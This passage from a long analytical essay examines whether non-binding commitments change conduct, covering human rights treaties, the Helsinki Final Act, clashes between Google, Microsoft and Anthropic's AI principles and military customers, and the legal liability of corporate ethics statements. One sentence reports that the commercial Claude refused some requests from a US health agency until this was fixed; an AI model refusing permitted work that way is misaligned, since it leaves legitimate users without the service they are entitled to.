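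*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, was one of the first large comparisons of countries that had and had not ratified human rights treaties. It covered 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas, including torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries that had ratified generally had better records, but this advantage disappeared once Hathaway allowed for other influences, such as wealth and democracy. Ratification then often went with worse practices than expected. Hathaway suggested that governments may ratify to relieve pressure for real change. Her critics replied that her method could not separate the treaties' effects from governments' reasons for ratifying them.

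Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found a similar pattern in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), which covers government repression from 1976 to 1999. Ratification by itself did not reduce repression and sometimes coincided with more of it. But countries whose citizens had stronger ties to international non-governmental organisations tended to have better records. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that governments make empty promises that campaigners can later use against them. Their evidence also has a selection problem, because governments that let their citizens join such organisations are probably less repressive already.

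In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons argues that human rights treaties are likely to matter most in countries between stable democracy and harsh dictatorship, where people have both a reason to use them and some chance of success. In her account, citizens of stable democracies have little to gain because they already enjoy most of the rights in question, and people in harsh dictatorships cannot safely go to court or organise. Her statistics on torture and several other rights broadly fit this argument. But countries partway to democracy are also changing for many other reasons, so it is difficult to tell how much of any improvement is due to the treaties.

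Most of the data behind this research comes from annual reports by organisations such as Amnesty International. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that their writers have become stricter over time, so a government that behaved no worse would receive worse scores. After adjusting for this, he found that ratifying the convention against torture was associated with better treatment of prisoners and other citizens, rather than worse. The discouraging results may therefore partly reflect better monitoring.

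### The Helsinki Final Act

The best-known success of an unenforceable text is the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in August 1975. The Soviet Union wanted Western governments to accept Europe's postwar borders. Western negotiators asked for something in return, so the Act included respect for human rights among its ten principles, along with promises about family visits, emigration and the circulation of newspapers.

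Soviet leaders apparently did not expect the human rights passages of the Final Act to cause them much trouble. The text also affirmed that states should not intervene in one another's internal affairs, and no court could apply it. But the signatories had agreed to publish it and make it widely known at home. Official Soviet newspapers printed it in full, so Soviet citizens could read what their government had promised other countries.

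In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected reports of imprisonment, religious persecution and refused emigration, matched them to passages in the Final Act, and sent the results to the governments that had signed it. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77 cited the Final Act and two UN covenants that the government had ratified, and offered to discuss how to carry them out.

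Quoting the government's own commitments had a practical advantage over denouncing communism. The dissidents did not need to persuade anyone that free speech was good, because the government had already signed a document supporting it, and prosecutors had to explain why quoting that document was a crime. Polish strikers used the same approach in August 1980, when the first of their 21 demands was for free trade unions in accordance with an international labour convention that Poland had ratified.

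The Final Act's most useful provision turned out to be its plan for a follow-up meeting. Delegations met in Belgrade from 1977 to 1978, in Madrid from 1980 to 1983 and in Vienna from 1986 to 1989 to review how states had carried out the agreement. Dissidents wrote reports in time for these meetings, with names and dates that Western diplomats could raise. The United States Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance with the agreement, and in 1978 American campaigners founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch.

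The meetings also worked by consensus, and at Belgrade the Soviet Union kept any serious discussion of human rights out of the closing document. By the Vienna meeting, Moscow wanted to host a human rights conference, and Western governments made their consent depend on progress, including the release of political prisoners. The Vienna document of January 1989 let any state ask another about a human rights case and required an answer.

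Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that all this helped to bring down communist rule in Eastern Europe, by giving scattered opponents a common cause and making repression riskier for governments that wanted Western trade and respect. The details of who cited the text, and when, support his point about a common cause. But the immediate result for many of the people involved was prison. Orlov received seven years in a labour camp followed by five in exile, and in 1982 the last active members of the Moscow group shut it down under threat of prosecution.

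The large improvements came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. He faced a failing economy and an expensive war in Afghanistan, and might have relaxed controls without any agreement. Romania and Albania also give reason for caution about crediting the Final Act. Romania signed it and remained one of the most repressive states in Europe until its government fell in December 1989. Albania refused to take part, but its one-party system collapsed about a year later. One non-signatory is a very small comparison group, but these cases suggest that the Final Act had a clearer effect on how people opposed these governments than on whether the governments survived.

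### Features that recur where signing mattered

| Case | Who checked | Repeated review | Exclusion | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, first version | Members graded themselves | Yearly | Possible, never used | Fewer accidents; no faster cuts in pollution |
| Responsible Care with certification | Hired auditors, on procedures | Every three years | Possible | No further change detected |
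| Nuclear power institute | The institute, with a regulator behind it | Yes | Regulator could close a plant | Lower risk of accidents, according to Rees |
| UN Global Compact | Nobody verified reports; outsiders could complain | Yearly report | For failing to report | More policies; serious problems remained |
| Business Roundtable | Nobody | None | None | No improvement in violations |
| Helsinki Final Act | Citizens' groups and other governments | Three long meetings by 1989 | None | Real but disputed |

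The two strongest cases both include outside checking, but the chemical industry's experience shows that hiring an auditor is not enough. The checker has to examine conduct and report the findings to somebody who can act on them. King and Lenox call for "informed outsiders", and think that journalists or campaign groups might do the job as well as regulators. They add that their study was possible only because American law makes plants report what they release. In most industries, outsiders would not have had the figures.

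People affected by a promise also need wording they can apply. Residents near an American chemical plant could look up its emissions, but Responsible Care gave them no number to compare the emissions with. A Soviet citizen whom the authorities had barred from joining a spouse abroad could point to a passage on exactly that subject. Rajgopal told Columbia Business School that customers were the best remaining check on corporate pledges until someone could enforce them, and cited the boycotts of Nike over child labour. But customers can act only on what they find out, so they are in a weaker position than the residents or the Soviet citizen.

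Self-review by signatories did little. Global Compact members wrote annual reports that nobody had to verify, as did chemical companies before certification. Outsiders could complain to the Compact about "systematic and egregious abuses", but Berliner and Prakash note that the member listings on its website did not show these complaints or their results. At the Helsinki meetings, by contrast, other governments could question a state about a particular prisoner and raise the case again at the next session.

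There is less evidence that expelling members works, because neither Responsible Care nor the Global Compact expelled many members for bad conduct. The threat of expulsion is useful if the offender cares about losing its membership. But expelling the Soviet Union from the Helsinki process would have freed it from answering questions in Madrid and Vienna, and the dissidents would have lost the audience for their reports.

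## What happened when company AI principles stood in the way of military contracts

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each had a military or intelligence customer that wanted something the company's principles ruled out. Google let a Pentagon contract lapse, published a list of things it would not build, and removed the list less than seven years later. Microsoft shut off part of its service to an Israeli intelligence unit. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions on its AI model, Claude, and the US government blacklisted the company. Each company had written the relevant text alone, so no reluctant co-signatory had weakened it, but the company could also change it without anyone else's agreement.

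### Google's list of things it would not build

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In spring 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter saying the company should stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google then said it would not renew its Maven contract. It published its AI principles only days later, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, so the protest ended Google's part in Maven before employees could cite the principles.

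The principles of 7 June 2018 consist of seven objectives, most of them about as general as those of the Rome Call, and a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue". In it, Google promised not to "design or deploy AI" in four areas:

- Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
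- Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
- Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
- Anything built for a purpose at odds with generally recognised human rights and international legal principles.

The obligation is strong and falls on Google itself, but the entries vary in precision. A missile guidance system would clearly breach the second entry. The first is a cost-benefit test that Google would carry out itself, and the third relies on norms that the text does not identify. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the principles followed months of debate inside the company over Maven. It is debatable whether Maven would have breached them. Google could have said that the software's principal purpose was to recognise objects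 in video, and a critic could have answered that finding a target directly facilitates an attack on it.

Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. This left many uses hard to classify, since an army can use the same cloud service for payroll and for planning operations. Google itself decided whether a project complied with its principles. It announced an outside advisory council in March 2019 but dissolved it nine days later, after employees objected to one member.

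### What the list prevented

The best evidence that the list had an effect is Google's withdrawal in October 2018 from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also said it lacked some government certifications the contract required, so it might have had to withdraw anyway. That December, it announced it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the policy questions.

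The same principles did not keep Google out of later contracts. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In December 2022, Google won a share of the Pentagon contract that replaced JEDI, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The principles had not changed, so the missing certifications seem to have been the bigger obstacle in 2018. But the new contract had several suppliers, so Google could leave particular tasks to the others.

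Google said Nimbus was not meant for sensitive military work related to weapons or intelligence, but some of its staff disagreed. In 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, signed a letter arguing that military contracts conflicted with the company's principles. Google also fired about 50 employees that year after sit-ins over Nimbus. The protesters could cite the principles, but only management could decide whether the contracts violated them.

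On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, explained in a blog post that a global competition for AI leadership was now under way, that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. The new principles no longer name weapons or surveillance, but they promise human oversight and, much like the fourth entry on the old list, respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

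In 2018 Pichai called Google's principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research", but the same page promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Google therefore did not break its principles by deleting part of them. The deletion still withdrew part of the 2018 promise, even if Google was right to help democratic governments defend themselves.

The president of the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some of Google's staff, complained that the company had not consulted its employees or the public. About 300 DeepMind employees in London later sought to join a union, partly because of the change. Google didn't restore the list. In July 2025 it received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and that December its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools.

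While it was in force, the list probably delayed some of Google's military work and may have stopped proposals that outsiders never heard about. It did not stop Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other companies, including Palantir.

### A million calls an hour

Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency roughly comparable to the American National Security Agency, was a customer of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Azure's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and the unit did not need Microsoft to change them.

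On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and a Hebrew-language outlet reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls made by millions of Palestinians. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and leaked company documents. The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, and it aimed to store "a million calls an hour" with Azure. The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, although it was unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said that the army had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza, and several sources said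 that the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft (2025) had already announced in May, after protests by employees, that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service or used its technology to harm people. Microsoft admitted in the same statement that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August reports, senior executives worried that some staff in Israel had concealed what they knew during the review, according to Guardian reporting collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

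The second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, examined Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and messages without opening the ministry's files. These records contained evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft disabled the subscriptions concerned but continued the rest of its business with the ministry.

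By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. GeekWire cited the Guardian's report that it had done so in early August and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft enforced its term by ending the service, but the surveillance could continue with another company.

### The text Microsoft relied on

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a memo to employees, Microsoft's president Smith (2025) gave the reason: "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians." He said the company had applied this principle for more than two decades and noted that its standard terms of service prohibit such use.

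Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the final report of June 2026, also cites the company's Acceptable Use Policy, its code of conduct for AI services and its human rights commitments, which follow United Nations and OECD guidelines for business. The terms of service had the practical effect because they applied to the customer, while the human rights commitments describe how Microsoft itself should check for risks.

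Neither document mentions the Rome Call, which Smith had signed for Microsoft in 2020, and neither does the May 2025 statement or its August update. Someone may have raised it privately, but it would have been awkward to cite because its privacy principle protects "users", and the user of Azure was Unit 8200, not the people on the recordings. Read literally, the principle supports Microsoft's decision not to open the files at least as well as its decision to disable the service.

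The role of journalism is easier to establish. Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its commitments to customers. IHRB, a research institute on business and human rights, concludes in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that Microsoft acted because of the reporting and the legal review that followed, rather than criticism from its own staff. This fairly describes what changed between May and September, but the reporters depended on people inside Microsoft and on leaked documents, and employee protests had helped prompt the first review. The protests alone had limited power. Microsoft fired two employees after a sit-in at Smith's office, and in December shareholders rejected a proposal for an assessment of its human rights checks, as The National (2026) reported.

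European law is a plausible second cause, particularly of what Microsoft did later. In a 2022 justice ministry opinion, Israeli officials warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting services to Israel. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) describes the complaint, which alleges that the company helped remove evidence from European data centres.

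A team from Microsoft's headquarters then travelled to Israel to question local managers. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, published in May 2026, reports that the company feared legal and regulatory risks in Europe, and that the Israeli office had not been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. General manager Alon Haimovich and several managers responsible for governance left, and Microsoft put the office under its French subsidiary. In its own announcement, quoted by The National (2026), the company said only that Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised the office's growth. In August 2026 Microsoft appointed Nati Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's business in Israel for a decade, as general manager (Globes, *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager*, 2026).

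Microsoft never said that European law influenced its decision, and it disabled the services more than two months before the Irish complaint. This timing suggests that the reporting prompted the shutdown and that legal risk made it harder for Microsoft to take no further action.

In the final report, Microsoft promised stricter checks before national security contracts, closer oversight of employees with foreign security clearances, and a channel for staff to report concerns anonymously. The Decoder pointed out that the report did not mention the departures in Israel and that nobody had examined the data itself. Campaign groups including EFF, an American digital rights organisation, had asked Microsoft the month before to release the investigation's findings, but received a summary that the company had written.

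Microsoft could afford to enforce the term. In 2023 it had expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, less than a thousandth of its revenue over such a period. It may also have lost other Israeli business as a result. Globes reports that defence units have moved much of their computing to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry would probably renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale.

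### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic was already a military supplier when its dispute with the Pentagon began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company received an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

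These prohibitions were only written terms. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The department had not treated the prohibitions as a danger, and while they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.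 For instance, an agency might lawfully buy records of people's movements and use AI to turn them into profiles of millions of citizens.

The first argument depends on what current models can do, so a more reliable Claude would weaken it. The second would become stronger as models improved, unless legislators changed the law.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the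 first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military.

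Critics do not see Anthropic as a company that kept out of war. IHRB points out that it accepted a military contract, that its model was part of Palantir's Maven platform, and that the military used its technology in lethal operations before the break. Google had left the Maven programme in 2018. Anthropic's surveillance restriction is also narrower than it sounds, because it protects only Americans. An American agency could have used Claude to record a foreign population's calls, as Unit 8200 did with Azure, without breaching this restriction, even though Unit 8200's archive breached Microsoft's terms.

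### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The government's main argument is about who decides how a democracy uses force. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Voters can replace a president but not Amodei. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to the administration, adds a practical concern that a military that builds Claude into essential systems faces uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over some lawful uses.

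The government cited a small example of this kind of problem from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed this. But the court found nothing to suggest that the agency was unhappy with the outcome, and the Pentagon used a different version, in which Anthropic's monitoring software could not intervene.

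A Pentagon spokesperson had said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two restrictions ruled out nothing the department wanted to do, and it objected only to being bound by them. Anthropic would not rely on the department's reading of what the law allows. The two sides disagreed more about which of them would decide what was allowed than about what the military should do.

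The veto argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Amodei had offered to help it do, but a weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in non-military work.

Two courts considered the punishment and disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused the procurement statute, though she accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers. The government had first claimed that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its deployed models, then backed away from the claim. Lin also noted that the department had continued to pursue a contract after the designation, telling the company "we are very close here".

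The federal appeals court in Washington considered a parallel designation under a different statute. In April it declined to suspend that designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the management of military technology during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one, and the majority found "ample support" for the department's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

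Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based this on the court's record of reversing rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

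In an April order, the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that the "impetus" for the designation was Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses. But neither case is about whether Anthropic's restrictions were wise, and neither court could have ordered Anthropic to keep them.

### Why some wording lasted longer

| | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named acts | Building weapons; surveillance against "internationally accepted norms" | Mass surveillance of civilians | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare |
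| Form | Published principles | Terms of service | Usage policy in the Pentagon's contracts |
| Who interpreted it | Google | Microsoft, advised by a law firm | Disputed between Anthropic and the Pentagon |
| Cost of obeying | A chance at JEDI, worth up to $10 billion | Part of a partnership worth hundreds of millions | Up to $200 million, and much other business |
| Who exposed the conflict | Employees | Journalists, with inside sources | The two parties, while negotiating |
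| Outcome | Google removed the list | Microsoft disabled services, probably after the data had moved | Anthropic kept the terms; the government blacklisted it |

The two texts that lasted name acts that an outsider can recognise. When the Guardian described an archive of a whole population's phone calls, Microsoft could hardly deny that this was mass surveillance. Google's wording would have left Microsoft more room by starting a debate about which norms are internationally accepted. But naming an act does not ensure that a promise lasts, because Google's promise on weapons was fairly clear and Google dropped it anyway.

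Both texts were also part of an agreement with a customer, so Microsoft had a reason to disable the service that did not depend on its opinion of the war in Gaza. The Pentagon had to ask Anthropic for any change, and the request started an argument that both sides soon took to the press. Google could delete its list without anyone else's consent, so it could choose when to do so and publish its explanation at the same time.

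However, a contract term binds the customer without obliging the supplier to enforce it. The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded had no rights under Microsoft's terms of service. If Anthropic had given in on 27 February, no member of the public could have used the old contract to make it reinstate the restrictions. Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions in private. The two that became famous are the ones it chose to defend, so they make such terms look more likely to survive negotiation than they are.

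To enforce its principles, a company also needs a way to stop supplying the service. Microsoft could switch off subscriptions running on its own servers. Anthropic could not have switched off a forbidden use inside the Pentagon; it could only have complained or ended the contract. Google may have less freedom than either in Israel. Globes reports that its Nimbus agreement, like Amazon's, is believed to be difficult to cancel unilaterally. If that is right, a company can sign away its power to apply its principles several years before it needs to use that power.

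The managers of all three companies could amend the texts, and so far only their reluctance to do so has protected them. Anthropic showed how much that reluctance can vary within one company in February 2026, when it defied the Pentagon over two contract terms but dropped the promise of a unilateral pause from its safety policy. A pause would have been expensive, and no customer was publicly demanding that Anthropic drop the promise. Anthropic could present the new safety policy as a revision, while giving in to Hegseth would have looked like surrender.

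Companies could make their principles harder to amend. Google could have promised in 2018 to keep its list for ten years, or to change it only with the consent of an outside board. Its decision to drop the list in 2025 would then have been a breach that employees could point to. Such a promise would also have tied the company to wording that might prove mistaken, which is presumably why companies seldom make one.

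Even a company that never changes its AI principles controls only its own sales. Other firms took over Google's work on Maven, Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had plenty of other suppliers. A customer would be denied the service only if every capable supplier refused the same use. The suppliers could jointly promise to refuse only what the one most eager for military business would agree to refuse.

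## When a court or regulator will hold a signatory to its words

Outsiders, such as the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded, usually cannot sue a company for ignoring its own principles. But American and European law sometimes lets customers, investors or regulators take action against the company over its statement of those principles.

The legal wrong is misleading people, and a broken promise is only evidence of it. A company that advertises outside testing but skips it may be liable, while one that never mentions testing deceives no one by skipping it. The first company can fix the problem by doing the tests or withdrawing the advertisement. Google was safer announcing that it had dropped its list than it would have been secretly abandoning the list and leaving it on the website.

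### Investors and puffery

Shareholders who sue for fraud under American securities law must show, among other things, that a company misled them about something a reasonable investor would consider important, and that this cost them money. The company often answers that its statement was "puffery", meaning too general for a reasonable investor to rely on, and codes of ethics contain many statements of that kind.

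Mark Hurd was chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2006, when the public learned that the company had hired detectives to monitor directors, employees and journalists. He also became chairman, promoted a stronger code of ethics and wrote its preface. In 2010 he resigned after an investigation found that he had falsified expense reports and lied about his relationship with a contractor. The share price dropped, and shareholders who put the loss at $10 billion argued that his conduct had made the company's statements about ethics false.

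The retirement fund lost in *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard*. Christensen (2017) wrote for a federal appeals court that a misleading statement must be "capable of objective verification" and that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational". He feared that a different rule "could turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud". He also thought the code could hardly have influenced a reasonable investor, because regulations required Hewlett-Packard to publish ethics standards.

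This reasoning is convincing for a sentence like "we make ethical decisions" but less convincing for another sentence in the code, "We maintain accurate business records", which a doctored expense report contradicts. The court read even the code's present-tense sentences as opinions about how staff should behave, not as claims that everyone always did. Pomerantz, a law firm that represents shareholders, objects in *Misrepresentations About Company Ethics Policies Should Be Actionable* that many corporate scandals begin with exactly the lapses such codes address. Christensen did allow that the case might have been closer if Hurd's misconduct had resembled the 2006 spying, because investors could then have understood the new code as a promise not to do that again.

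Another appeals court reached a similar result two years later. The health insurer Cigna had told its employees in a code of ethics that "we have a responsibility to act with integrity in all we do". Its annual reports mentioned policies for complying with regulations and "significant resources" devoted to them. Between April 2014 and December 2015, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, sent Cigna more than 75 notices of violations. In January 2016 the agency stopped Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, Cabranes (2019) called the code "a textbook example of 'puffery'" and found the annual reports too tentative to mislead anyone.

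He contrasted them with the prospectus of JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, which the same court had considered in 2014. JinkoSolar told investors that it had installed pollution equipment, that environmental teams at each factory were "on duty 24 hours", and that it had received no penalties by the end of 2009. Shareholders alleged that the equipment was failing to prevent serious pollution when the company sold them the shares. The court let their case go ahead because an investor could reasonably take so much detail as reassurance that the precautions worked. Even if the description of the equipment and teams was true, leaving out the continuing pollution could make it misleading.

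An ethics code can still expose a company to legal risk. The jewellery chain Signet faced allegations of widespread sexual harassment, although its code said that it based employment decisions solely on merit and disciplined employees for misconduct. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the board adopted the code every year and the company incorporated it into its securities filings. Signet cited the Cigna ruling to try to end the case, but Judge Colleen McMahon held that Cigna had not changed the established law on what matters to investors, as Pomerantz reports in *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud*. Signet later settled for $240 million, according to the lawyers Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen, but the suit also concerned its lending to customers, so the settlement cannot be attributed to the code alone.

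### Consumers in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a customer has to persuade the agency to act or use a state law instead.

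The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned it on, when most users had it on automatically and could not turn it off. The agency also alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but had kept them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. No law had required it to make either promise, but both were specific enough for the agency to compare with what the software did.

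A settlement can also turn a voluntary statement into a binding duty. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. The resulting order prohibited further misrepresentations about privacy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had violated that order.

State laws can apply to statements that do not look like advertisements. In the late 1990s, critics accused Nike of tolerating abuse and illegally low pay in its suppliers' Asian factories. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents that workers received legal wages and were protected from physical and sexual abuse. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's laws on false advertising and unfair competition. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, where the US Constitution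 protects even many mistaken statements.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three. It held that a company's factual statements about its own operations, made to potential customers to help sell its products, count as commercial speech, which has less free-speech protection. The dissenting judges thought this unfair, since Nike's critics could make mistakes about the factories at much lower legal risk than Nike could. No court decided whether Nike's statements were true. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without a ruling, and in 2003 Nike settled by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to a labour monitoring group.

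Under the reasoning in *Kasky*, a company's press release about signing an ethics declaration could create liability in California if it made factual claims about the company's products or practices and was meant to attract customers. Kasky could not bring the same case today, because in 2004 California voters limited private suits under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws to people who had lost money or property, and he had claimed no loss of his own.

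### The European test for codes of conduct

The European Union has a rule written specifically for codes of conduct. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company that breaks a commitment in a code misleads consumers if it meets all of these conditions:

- It has undertaken to be bound by the code.
- The commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified".
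- It indicates, in its dealings with consumers, that the code binds it.
- The breach is likely to make an average consumer take a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have taken.

These conditions combine obligation and precision, which Abbott and colleagues rated separately. A commitment must be both firm and verifiable, so a measurable target that the company merely hopes to meet does not qualify. A company can also avoid being held to a code it has signed by never mentioning the code to customers.

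The directive does not make the code itself law. In a 2018 case about a Spanish bank and a code on mortgages, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that member states need not give such codes binding force. A 2024 amendment, which takes effect on 27 September 2026, adds stricter rules for environmental claims but does not change the directive's wording on codes.

The directive also has a separate blacklist of practices that are always unfair, whether or not they influence anyone, and falsely claiming to have signed a code is one of them. If the Rome Call counts as a code, a company that displayed the Call's name without signing it would more clearly violate the directive than a signatory that ignored all six principles.

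### One principle, one commitment and one rule

Suppose a signatory of the Rome Call left customers' conversations on an unprotected server, in breach of the principle that systems must "respect the privacy of users". Shareholders who cited the principle would probably lose, since "respect" resembles the language of Cigna's code. European regulators would struggle too, because the Call contains no firm commitment to follow its principles. The FTC would look for a statement the company had made to its own customers, and would probably find one in the privacy policy. The signature could be useful background but is unlikely to support a claim by itself.

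The 2023 White House commitment to protect model weights with "a robust insider threat detection program" would be easier to check. "Robust" is open to argument, but a court could order a company to produce records showing whether it has a programme. It would be harder to show that anyone relied on the promise. People choosing a chatbot rarely ask how its developer guards against disloyal staff. Investors have more reason to care, because a thief who copied the weights could take much of the company's value. An investor's claim would still be difficult if it rested on the 2023 text alone, which described what companies would do. Changing a plan is not fraud, though announcing one that the company never meant to carry out can be. If a company later told investors falsely that the programme was in place, that statement would be at least as specific as JinkoSolar's description of its environmental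 teams.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy, contained a much stricter sentence. Published in December 2023, it allowed the release only of models with a "post-mitigation score" of "medium" or below, where the score was OpenAI's rating of the danger that remained after it had added safeguards. If internal records showed that the company had scored a model "high" and released it while still publishing this rule, a court could find that the rule misdescribed the company's practice without deciding how dangerous the model really was. Of the three sentences, this one would be the best basis for a claim, especially by business customers or investors who had asked about safety before paying.

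OpenAI assigned the score itself, so a lenient assessment would keep the company within its own rule. In Europe, one company's policy may not count as a code of conduct, but a consumer authority could instead use the directive's general ban on misleading people about "the extent of the trader's commitments".

### OpenAI's safety statements in Florida

Florida is testing some of these ideas in a lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, filed on 1 June 2026 mainly under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. According to Mealey's *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), the complaint opens with a screenshot from OpenAI's website describing ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", to which the state responds, "Not so."

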